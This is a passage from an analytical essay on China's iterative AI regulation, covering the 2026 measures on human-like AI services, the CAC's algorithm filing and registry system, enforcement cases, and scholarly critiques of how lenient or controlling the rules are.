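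Procuratorial Daily gives some early evidence of the results. In one cross-border case of AI-made fake news, an AI governance team at an unnamed university traced those responsible in 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72. One case is weak support for a general claim, and the newspaper also found that many short videos, illustrated posts and livestreams still carried unlabelled AI content. The third version of China's labelling duty is clearer than the first, but companies and users still often ignore it.

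On 10 April 2026 five agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. Han Kun, in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), calls them the first Chinese rules to treat the appeal of a human-like machine as the central risk. They would apply to the app only if its chatbot maintained an emotional relationship with users, as a virtual companion does. The company would then have to make clear that users are talking to an AI, and give extra protection to vulnerable groups such as children and older people.

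The 2026 measures repeat some earlier rules. The chatbot label dates from the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and the ban on addictive models from the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions. But both of those regulations deal mainly with content and how it spreads. An AI companion could follow every content rule and still leave a lonely user dependent on it, and the 2026 measures address that dependence.

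If the company then gave its chatbot a face, another text might apply, because the CAC has issued draft rules on digital virtual humans. The app's history supports the claim that each rule built on earlier ones, most clearly for filing and labelling. The rules also accumulate. Han Kun's general guide for companies, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), still lists both original regulations among those they must follow, so the operator of a companion app with a face-swap tool has five overlapping texts to read.

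### Do rules like these date too quickly?

Critics of piecemeal rules can easily point to the Deep Synthesis Provisions as an example. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partners signed them. By April 2023, three months after the provisions took effect, the CAC had published a draft of the next regulation. In Sheehan's account, the provisions technically covered ChatGPT because they listed tools for generating text, but their drafters had not foreseen how capable or popular such tools would become.

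The usual reply is that the method is meant to allow quick revision. Sheehan describes iteration as often "an intentional strategy" that lets regulators try several interventions and keep those that work best. Some evidence from the time supports this. In its March 2022 commentary, the CAC wrote that algorithm filing needed further refinement and called the new regulation a foundation for a more comprehensive legal system. The agency therefore expected revisions months before it had to make one in response to ChatGPT.

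A broad law would have had the same problem. The EU had been working on the AI Act for more than a year and a half when ChatGPT appeared, and its lawmakers then negotiated new rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, two years after China's generative AI measures took effect. China, using the approach Zhi defends, responded faster.

But moving quickly also caused problems. The April 2023 draft would have required providers to ensure that training data and generated content were true and accurate, a standard that Sheehan considered potentially impossible for a chatbot to meet. After a lively public debate, seven agencies issued a much milder text in July, which called for effective steps to improve accuracy rather than a guarantee. Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes the change as a sharp turn towards innovation. The consultation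 worked, but it had to fix a draft that the CAC had written in a hurry. Companies also have to read and apply each new version. Sheehan writes that regulators accept this confusion as part of governing a fast-changing technology, but the burden falls on companies rather than regulators.

A deeper weakness of the reply is that no outcome could count against the method if both a rule that lasts and a rule that soon needs another are successes, the second because revision was the plan. A fairer test is whether regulators identified what an earlier rule had failed to do and corrected it. The generative AI and labelling measures do fairly well, since each dealt with a specific omission. Officials' own understanding is harder to judge. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that CAC staff showed little grasp of technical details when they met ByteDance, and he expected such meetings to teach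 them. His evidence that regulators learned comes mostly from the sequence of rules and from talking to people involved, and he does not measure what each rule achieved.

The successive AI rules are also supposed to lead to a broader law. Sheehan compared them with China's internet rules of the 2000s and early 2010s, when ministries issued many narrow regulations before the legislature combined them in the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017. In 2023 he thought a draft AI law might appear that year or the next. As of 4 November 2026, China still had no national AI statute, according to Caixin.

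### How Zhang Linghan's argument differs from Zhi's

In an article published in April 2026, about two months before Zhi's interview, Zhang defends China's "small, fast and targeted approach". Zhang argues that the country's rules respond to concrete problems, focus on how people use a technology, and build on one another. Zhi would agree with all three points. But Zhang supports them by going through the rules from 2022 to 2026 and explaining what prompted each, whereas Zhi mostly asserts that the rules worked. Zhi also covers the use of court cases and local laws as trials for a national statute, which Zhang leaves out.

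Zhang's account also raises a difficulty for both of them, because it describes generative AI as a foundational tool whose risks can arise unpredictably in many settings. Rules for separate uses work best when each use has clear limits, and the 2023 measures already had to cover text, images, sound and video together. On this evidence, iteration has partly moved China towards broader rules, although the companion measures return to a narrow subject.

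Zhi and Zhang differ most on what should come next. Zhi wants lawmakers to learn more before passing a comprehensive law. Zhang's article sets no such condition and describes the current approach as part of a transition to a higher-level framework. In 2024, Zhang proposed improving that framework in steps. If lawmakers do so, they can keep revising the rules after passing a comprehensive law, so the record of the 2022 to 2026 rules does not by itself support waiting, as Zhi prefers.

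## How does algorithm filing work, and what has it achieved?

Zhi wants to strengthen algorithm filing, in which a company gives the CAC a description of its algorithms and its own assessment of their risks. The CAC keeps the filings in its algorithm registry and publishes a small part of each.

### From launch to filing number

A service must file if it has "public opinion properties" or capacity for "social mobilization", but the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions do not define these terms. Liu Tianlong (2025) notes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the problems of the filing duty, that companies have to look to a separate CAC regulation on security assessments. That regulation lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and similar services, and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could mobilize people for a particular activity.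 The law firm Guantao, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, advises companies to read the test broadly, because it may cover any service that provides information to the public.

Suppose a company launches a short-video app. It has ten working days from the launch to file through the CAC's website. Guangzhou's industry bureau explains the steps in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. The company files details about itself first, and can file its algorithm only after officials have accepted them. It then describes the algorithm and the product that uses it, and uploads four documents:

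- a signed commitment;
- an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety;
- a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety;
- the text it proposes to make public.

The online forms require much more information than the regulation mentions. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined screenshots in the system's user manual and found that a company must name each data set used to train the model, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The forms do not require the code, and Sheehan and Du concluded that filing gives officials no direct access to the algorithm.

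Companies fill in one of seven self-assessment templates, depending on the type of algorithm. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the templates in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. In all seven, the company explains how it reduces risks and protects users' rights. The template for personalised recommendation also covers the diversity of content, the one for dispatching work includes an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions, and those for generative AI cover the security of the model and its data. The templates vary with what the software does but not with how much harm it could cause, which is one of Liu's complaints. For example, a hobby forum and a national news app would fill in the same recommendation template.

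Officials then have 30 working days to decide, according to Asia Growth Partners. They issue a filing number and publish the entry if the documents are complete, and otherwise refuse the filing and give reasons. The company must display the number prominently in its app, with a link to the public entry. It has ten working days to report any later change, and 20 to cancel the filing if it closes the service. Deep synthesis and generative AI services must also file this way.

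### Filing or approval?

Under the rules, a company launches first and files afterwards, but many accounts describe filing as permission. When the CAC published 487 deep synthesis filings in August 2024, Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) called them "newly filed algorithms", but Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported them as approvals. Pi and colleagues also call the system "pre-market approval" and a condition of market access.

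That description does not fit the ten-day rule, but it is closer to what companies face. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now ask for a filing number before they list a new app. A company that plans to file after launch may therefore be unable to launch its app.

Large language models go through a separate, much stricter procedure. A company that offers one to the public applies to the provincial branch of the CAC and submits its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. According to the Guangzhou guide, it also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters switched on and one without. The unfiltered account lets officials see what the model produces on its own. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model, often requiring the company to change it, and then the national office reviews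 and tests it again. A company that only builds on a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter registration, with no safety assessment report.

Pi and colleagues, by contrast, describe the review of the short-video app as a procedural check, and Liu says officials examine only the form of a filing. So the CAC tests chatbots before the public can use them, but may accept a recommendation algorithm's self-assessment without checking whether it is true. Outsiders cannot be sure how thoroughly officials review filings, and Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the review.

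Because of this uncertainty, Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of filing, as Liu describes. Some regard it as a licence in effect, since an unfiled product cannot enter the market. Others treat it as official confirmation of a provider's standing, or as a notification that officials must accept once the papers are in order. Liu prefers to call it a factual act, meaning that officials only collect and archive information, without changing the company's rights. The classification matters when officials reject a company's filing. If filing is a licence, the rejection bars the product from the market, whereas if it is a factual act, the company has failed to complete some paperwork and may face a penalty for that.

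Liu says that filing is not a licence, but the same article recommends strict review and firm approval before launch, which would make it one. Another Chinese article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), finds that the authorities do not fully carry out their filing duties and that the supporting rules are incomplete. Its recommendations are more modest than Liu's: clearer procedures for accepting documents and asking for corrections, review standards for different classes of algorithm, and random inspections after filing.

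### What the registry contains

The CAC published its first 30 filings in August 2022. Pi and colleagues compiled the CAC's published lists and counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Algorithms for generative AI services made up 67.3 per cent, and technical support for such services another 20 per cent. Only about 740 entries were for recommendation, ranking, search, filtering and dispatch combined, the uses for which the CAC had created the registry.

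Growth on this scale shows that many companies comply, and not only because they fear punishment. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm. That is ten times the highest fine in the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions.

The CAC lists large-model filings separately. It announced 48 new generative AI services and 46 registered applications for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

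The public entries contain very little. In 2022 Sheehan and Du read the first batch and found most entries to be a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social media platform, described its list of trending searches roughly as follows:

popularity = (searches + discussion + dissemination) × interaction rate

The formula may be accurate, but as Sheehan and Du point out, someone who knew nothing about Weibo's system could have guessed it. It gives no weights, does not define the interaction rate, and omits any adjustment by staff or officials, so it doesn't help a user who suspects that Weibo has buried a topic.

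The disclosures have not become much easier to use either. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) reported that ordinary users could look up filings on the website, and Liu also describes a public query function. But Pi and colleagues found no way to search, filter or explore the registry as a whole. The CAC releases batches of entries as Word documents, which researchers have to download and combine. Liu adds that providers largely decide what to disclose, and that trade secrets give them a reason to disclose little.

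Pi and colleagues compared this with Britain's register of algorithms in central government, which had about 80 records by 2025. British departments publish far more than the Chinese state, which collects detailed information but shares little of it. The British records include how a tool works, its data and its risks, but nobody checks them and there is no penalty for leaving a tool out. In one record, for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse, the police promised an impact assessment before deployment. They never added one, and the record did not show that they had put the project on hold. The comparison is limited because the British register covers public bodies, while the Chinese one mostly covers companies.

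Even entries with little detail are useful when taken together. They show, for example, that 76 per cent of the organisations had filed only one algorithm, and that the AI company DeepSeek first appeared in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. Pi and colleagues see this view of the whole industry as one of the registry's main functions, along with oversight and a structure to which regulators can add new duties. Sheehan and Du had argued in 2022 that officials would learn from even a skeletal registry what they did not know, and could then demand more. The later demands on generative AI companies support this prediction. But Pi and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the registry works, so their study cannot show that it has made any algorithm safer.

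### Did platforms change what they do?

The option to turn off personalised recommendations is the easiest change for a user to see. In the commentary that CSIS translated, Xiong Jie describes testing it on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and the shopping app Taobao as the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions took effect. The switches existed, but even an IT professional like Xiong, who was looking for them, needed some time to find them in several major apps.

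Turning recommendations off also made Zhihu less useful. Xiong's "Select" page then showed no more than three new items a day, repeated old answers, sometimes twice on the same page, and included nothing from the site's popular "Hot List". Xiong suspected that Zhihu was making the unpersonalised feed dull so that users would turn personalisation back on. This was one person's rough count on one app in the first days of the regulation, so it cannot show how platforms behave today. It does reveal a gap in the rule, which requires companies to stop personalising on request but sets no standard for the service that remains.

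It is also hard to credit the Provisions with giving users the option to turn off personalised recommendations. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应*, surveyed internet users in December 2021, three months before the regulation took effect. Over 45 per cent said they turned off personalised recommendations to avoid harm from algorithms. If so, many people already had the option, perhaps because of the earlier laws on e-commerce and personal information.

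The survey is the best evidence of users' experience before the rules. About 78 per cent said companies had charged them and other people different prices for the same thing, at least occasionally. Of those who had reported harmful content, two-thirds saw no less of it afterwards. Yet only 7 per cent wanted everyone to receive the same advertisements, so most people objected to particular uses of personalisation. The researchers sent out 15 million questionnaires and got 6,941 valid replies, fewer than one in 2,000, with two-thirds of them from men. They argue that the sample is still varied enough to be credible, but people with strong feelings about algorithms were probably more likely to answer. Xu and Cheng planned to repeat the survey to measure what the law had changed, but the first round alone provides only a baseline.

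Enforcement has had more visible effects. The CAC ran a campaign on algorithms in 2022, the year the first regulation took effect. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, as the law firm Han Kun reported in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The store told developers that their apps lacked the necessary licences and referred them to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. The Provisions helped remove products from the market within seven months of taking effect, though the products were unlicensed chatbots, not the fake videos the drafters had in mind.

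Penalties for established companies look milder. In April 2026 the CAC found that the video editor Jianying, the app Cat Box and the website Dream AI had failed to label AI-made content properly. The local regulator summoned the companies, ordered them to fix the problem and warned them, among other measures, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). By then, China had required visible labels on realistic AI-made media for more than three years. The regulator's response is some evidence that officials enforce this requirement, but the breach shows that a popular service could neglect it for some time.

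This evidence shows only that the rules changed what companies report to the state and that regulators can remove products that lack the required paperwork. Whether recommendation algorithms now treat users, workers or consumers better remains largely unmeasured.

### Control of information and leniency towards industry

Some critics argue that filing mainly helps the state control information. The filing criteria support this, since they cover services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. A company's internal hiring software could unfairly reject thousands of applicants and still not have to be filed. The blocked keywords in large-model filings also help control information, as do some of the earliest filed algorithms, which find and remove illegal content. Sheehan and Du also note that citizens have no role in judging whether an algorithm is biased. The government decides what counts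 as a risk, and in their view the registry reinforces the Communist Party's position as the final judge of risk and bias.

Algorithm filing is about protection as well as control. Every self-assessment template has a section on users' rights, and some early filings dealt with harm to migrant workers who deliver food. But only officials can read those sections, so the people they are meant to protect cannot check them.

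Angela Huyue Zhang, a different legal scholar from Zhang Linghan, makes almost the opposite complaint in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that China is too lenient with its AI industry. She says the generative AI measures and the local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly serve to signal that the government supports growth and to get ministries, cities and companies working towards it.

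Her explanation is that the state has little reason to regulate AI companies strictly, because it makes AI policy while also investing in the companies, supplying them with data and buying their products. American limits on chip exports and China's weak economy in 2023 made it even less willing to do so. The leadership would act if harms such as discrimination and job losses threatened political stability, but they had not yet done so.

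She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage and to leave regulators behind the technology. The government would probably respond decisively once a danger became obvious, but by then some AI harms may be irreversible. She does not base this forecast on an accident that stricter rules would have prevented. She mainly criticizes the 2023 measures and local laws, rather than the two earlier regulations. A 2025 national standard has since tightened one part of the system by requiring checks on training data, monitoring of outputs and management of risks after launch.

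The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different duties. Angela Zhang herself describes strict control of information alongside friendly treatment of industry. The filing system fits that description fairly well. Officials test what a chatbot will say before the public can use it, while the articles on platform workers and unfair prices carry no fine of their own. But Zhang underrates the potential of a pre-launch test designed for censorship to catch other dangers, if officials choose to look for them.

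### What a higher legal rank would change

Zhi's proposal to move filing into a higher-ranking legal instrument would fix several of these problems. Besides allowing higher fines, it could give the testing of large models a clearer legal basis. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the face-to-face part of that testing. A statute or administrative regulation could explicitly require approval before some systems launch, set a time limit and give rejected companies a way to appeal. That would also settle the dispute over whether filing is a licence.

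Requiring a formal licence for every filed algorithm could conflict with Zhi's wish for the law to encourage innovation, because it would burden the many small companies that have filed only one. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to decide which systems need a real inspection and require only notification for the rest.

Higher legal rank alone would not improve the inspections. If officials only check that a self-assessment is present, a larger fine raises the penalty for missing paperwork, but false or careless assessments still go undetected. Better review depends on staff who understand the technology and on standards for what a good assessment contains. A statute could also repeat today's vague disclosure duty and leave the public with more entries like Weibo's. Zhi asked for stronger transparency and safety assessment as well as higher rank, but did not specify what companies should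 reveal or how officials should verify it.

Lawmakers also need to decide separately who must file. Moving the present wording into a higher law would still leave out hiring software, which the public-opinion test doesn't cover. A March 2024 draft AI law by scholars, which Liu quotes, would have the authorities designate certain providers of "critical" AI and require them to file within seven working days of being notified. That test could cover hiring software, depending on how lawmakers defined "critical".
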